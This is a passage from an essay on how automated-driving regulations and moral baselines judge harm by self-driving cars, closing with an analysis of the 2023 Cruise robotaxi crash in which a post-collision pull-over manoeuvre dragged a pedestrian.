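The pedestrian on the bend would not trigger the fallback. To stop within 30 m, the car would have to brake at 6.7 m/s². The UN regulation speaks of an imminent collision risk when braking below 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision, and such a risk calls for an emergency manoeuvre. For a pedestrian crossing in plain view, the regulation requires the system to avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h. From that speed, braking at 6 m/s² would stop the car in 23 m. At higher speeds the system only has to reduce the potential for a collision. (The regulation applies to roads closed to pedestrians, so anyone on the carriageway is there unexpectedly.)

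One general requirement in the regulation resembles the philosophers' distinction between doing and allowing harm. The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it must avoid any other collision that it can safely avoid "without causing another one". The second duty covers collisions that begin with someone else's mistake, so the car may not let them happen if it can safely avoid them. But the duty doesn't apply when avoiding one collision would cause another, however many people the first would hurt. This is close to Foot's view that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to bring aid. Neither of the regulation's duties mentions inactivity, but people could still disagree about which baseline to use in deciding what the car "causes".

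The European Commission states a baseline for risk more directly, defining an unreasonable risk as one that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. We can use that standard to decide whether a fleet may operate, but not whether one car did harm on one bend, because a fleet that is safer than human drivers overall can still contain a car that runs someone over for no good reason.

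The UN's vehicle forum adopted a broader regulation, covering fully driverless systems, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months, so it is not yet in force as of early December 2026. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to run audited safety management systems and show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk.

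A working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) proposes replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is weaker, since a car can mitigate a risk without minimising it. According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. The car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and it might be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking space.

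That leaves the manufacturer to choose among defaults, some much more dangerous than others. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that a system leaving the conditions it was designed for must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules. However, SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that manufacturers need not report a car that completes its stop somewhere unsafe, or one that comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. Without such reports, regulators will find it hard to learn how often the default itself puts people at risk.

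A car's conduct is much easier to judge when it is stopped. With the brakes on, repeating the last command, centring the steering and braking all leave the car where it is. These three baselines gave different results on the bend but give the same result here, so the controller has something very like a null action.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi travelling alongside. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, the robotaxi moved to the right and braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. It stopped, then tried to pull over out of traffic, "pulling the individual forward".

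The second movement was a fallback manoeuvre that Cruise had designed its software to perform after any collision, to minimise safety risks and disruption. The car would often pull over but sometimes stay where it was, depending on factors such as where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. This time the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports that the car finally stopped on top of the pedestrian, whom first responders freed.

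The two parts of the crash call for different verdicts. Before its first stop, the car, much like the car on the bend, braked and still hit someone, and whether it did harm depends on the baseline. After that stop, the car would have stayed still under all three baselines, so under all three the dragging is harm that the car did.

The only baseline that excuses the dragging is the system's own fallback. The software's default after a side impact was to pull over, so compared with that baseline, the car changed nothing and harmed nobody. An engineered default can be a good plan for emergencies, but a program that measures harm against it can never classify following the plan as harmful.

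How a modeller groups actions also matters. If the whole response to a collision is a single manoeuvre, "stop and pull over", the program evaluates it once, before the car stops. If stopping and pulling over are separate manoeuvres, the program also evaluates the decision to move again, after the car has stopped and there is time to check whether anyone is under it.

Even then, double effect might have permitted the pull-over. Moving a car out of traffic is morally neutral in itself, the purpose was safety, and the software had not registered that the movement endangered anyone, so the model had no foreseen harm to weigh. The UN's lane-keeping regulation, which did not govern this car, has a better standard for such cases. It requires a system to respond to any collision that a competent and careful human driver could be expected to recognise, and a careful driver who had just hit a person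 lying in the road would not have driven on.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless vehicles and said that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary. According to Fox Business, the company estimated that the old software might have led to a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, about once every 10 million to 100 million miles. NHTSA closed its investigation after Cruise had ceased operations. Its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2025), records five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. In all five, the car took evasive action but could not prevent the collision.

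The update changed how the software selects a response, but it did not require the car to stay still after every collision. Requiring that would have been a mistake, because a car that stops on a level crossing or just beyond a blind bend needs to move.
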